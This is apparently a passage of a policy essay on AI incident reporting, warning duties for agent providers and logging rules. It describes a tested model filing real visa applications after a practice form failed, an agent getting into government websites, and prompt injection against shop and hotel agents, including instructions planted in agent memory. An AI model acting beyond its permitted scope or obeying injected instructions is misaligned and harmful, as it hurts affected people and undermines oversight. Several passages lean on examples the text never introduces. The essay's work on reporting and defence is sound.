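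Governments have become more interested since the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly in the companies that develop AI. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force responded by saying developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three US agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. As of 30 November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

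OpenAI told the Australian government that one of OpenAI's agents had got into government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government then accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One recommendation covers "agentic cyber incidents", but it commits the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, so the headline's suggestion that Australia will require such reporting is premature.

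Existing reporting schemes for AI developers have missed important incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research, or because AI firms, victims or government evaluators came forward. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. The retailer's incident was much smaller, so it would fall below the threshold too. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the break-in, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

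Schemes aimed at developers also miss the companies and individuals who run agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers agents and open models, which anyone can download and run. It notes that people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. AI companies would not necessarily see such an attack, so a scheme that covers only developers may receive no report of it.

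Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has made the proposal that best fits the travel agency's 400 emails, a voluntary international pilot that would collect reports of near misses as well as failures. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the pilot would start with shared categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway expect talks between experts, but nobody has set a timetable.

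Voluntary reporting lets the companies with the most to hide stay silent, but compulsory reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. Dempsey cites one account that puts recent incidents of misaligned behaviour by leading AI companies' products in the tens of thousands, not counting blocked emails. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to report harm and keep the reporting of failed attempts voluntary. Companies would send the text of an attack once, with a count of how often they saw it.

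Somebody would also have to decide which reports to pass on to other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for when an AI incident needs international coordination, and proposed a framework. Such criteria matter because an injection that works against one popular agent could reach dozens of countries in a day.

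### Warnings from agent providers

Requiring providers to warn customers would deal most directly with the weakness that threatens 600 shops. Legislators could extend the manufacturers' duty to inform users under the Cyber Resilience Act to hosted agents, and to serious weaknesses that a provider has confirmed but nobody is known to have exploited.

The AEPD suggests that organisations test agents whose use could seriously affect people and study incidents that other controllers have reported. Studying those incidents is hard because most notifications to European regulators are confidential. A provider can see many customers' agents at once, so it is often the only party that can share lessons from one customer's incident with others.

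A warning sent to 600 shops may reach an attacker before the provider has a fix. The risk is greater than usual with prompt injection, because a complete fix may never come. But the provider can usually tell customers what to switch off without explaining how the attack works. In the metadata example, it could advise the shops to block attachments or stop the agent from emailing new addresses, and publish the details later.

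Too many warnings would also lead shops to ignore them. Every agent can be injected in principle, so a duty to report every successful test would produce many alerts that shops could not act on. The duty should apply only once the provider has confirmed a specific route to customers' data, money or important records, and each warning should include a step the customer can take.

### Required logs

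None of these measures would help the hotel unless it could connect the man's questions. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but a hotel's support agent is not one. A broader rule could require any company whose agent reads personal data or moves money to record what the agent read, which tools it called and who received the result.

The AEPD notes that access to a database may result from the agent's design, its configuration or a user's prompt, and a useful record would show which of these was the cause. The hotel would also have to search the records by guest, because the man wrote from several addresses and no single conversation looked suspicious.

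Such logs would themselves be a privacy risk. The AEPD warns that they hold information about an agent's users, the people whose data the agent handles, and possibly people whose data should never have been there. Some of these people could ask to see what a company has recorded about them. An outsider who obtained the logs might also learn more from them than the agent would have revealed.

A company could keep less text by storing the full content for a limited time, such as 90 days, where the agent can't reach it, and keeping only a list of tool calls and recipients after that. The hotel could then still find all three weeks of questions if the guest complained soon after her stay. But 90 days would be too short to trace an instruction that an attacker planted in an agent's memory six months earlier, so a company whose agent has long-term memory should keep a record of each entry's source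 for as long as it keeps the entry.
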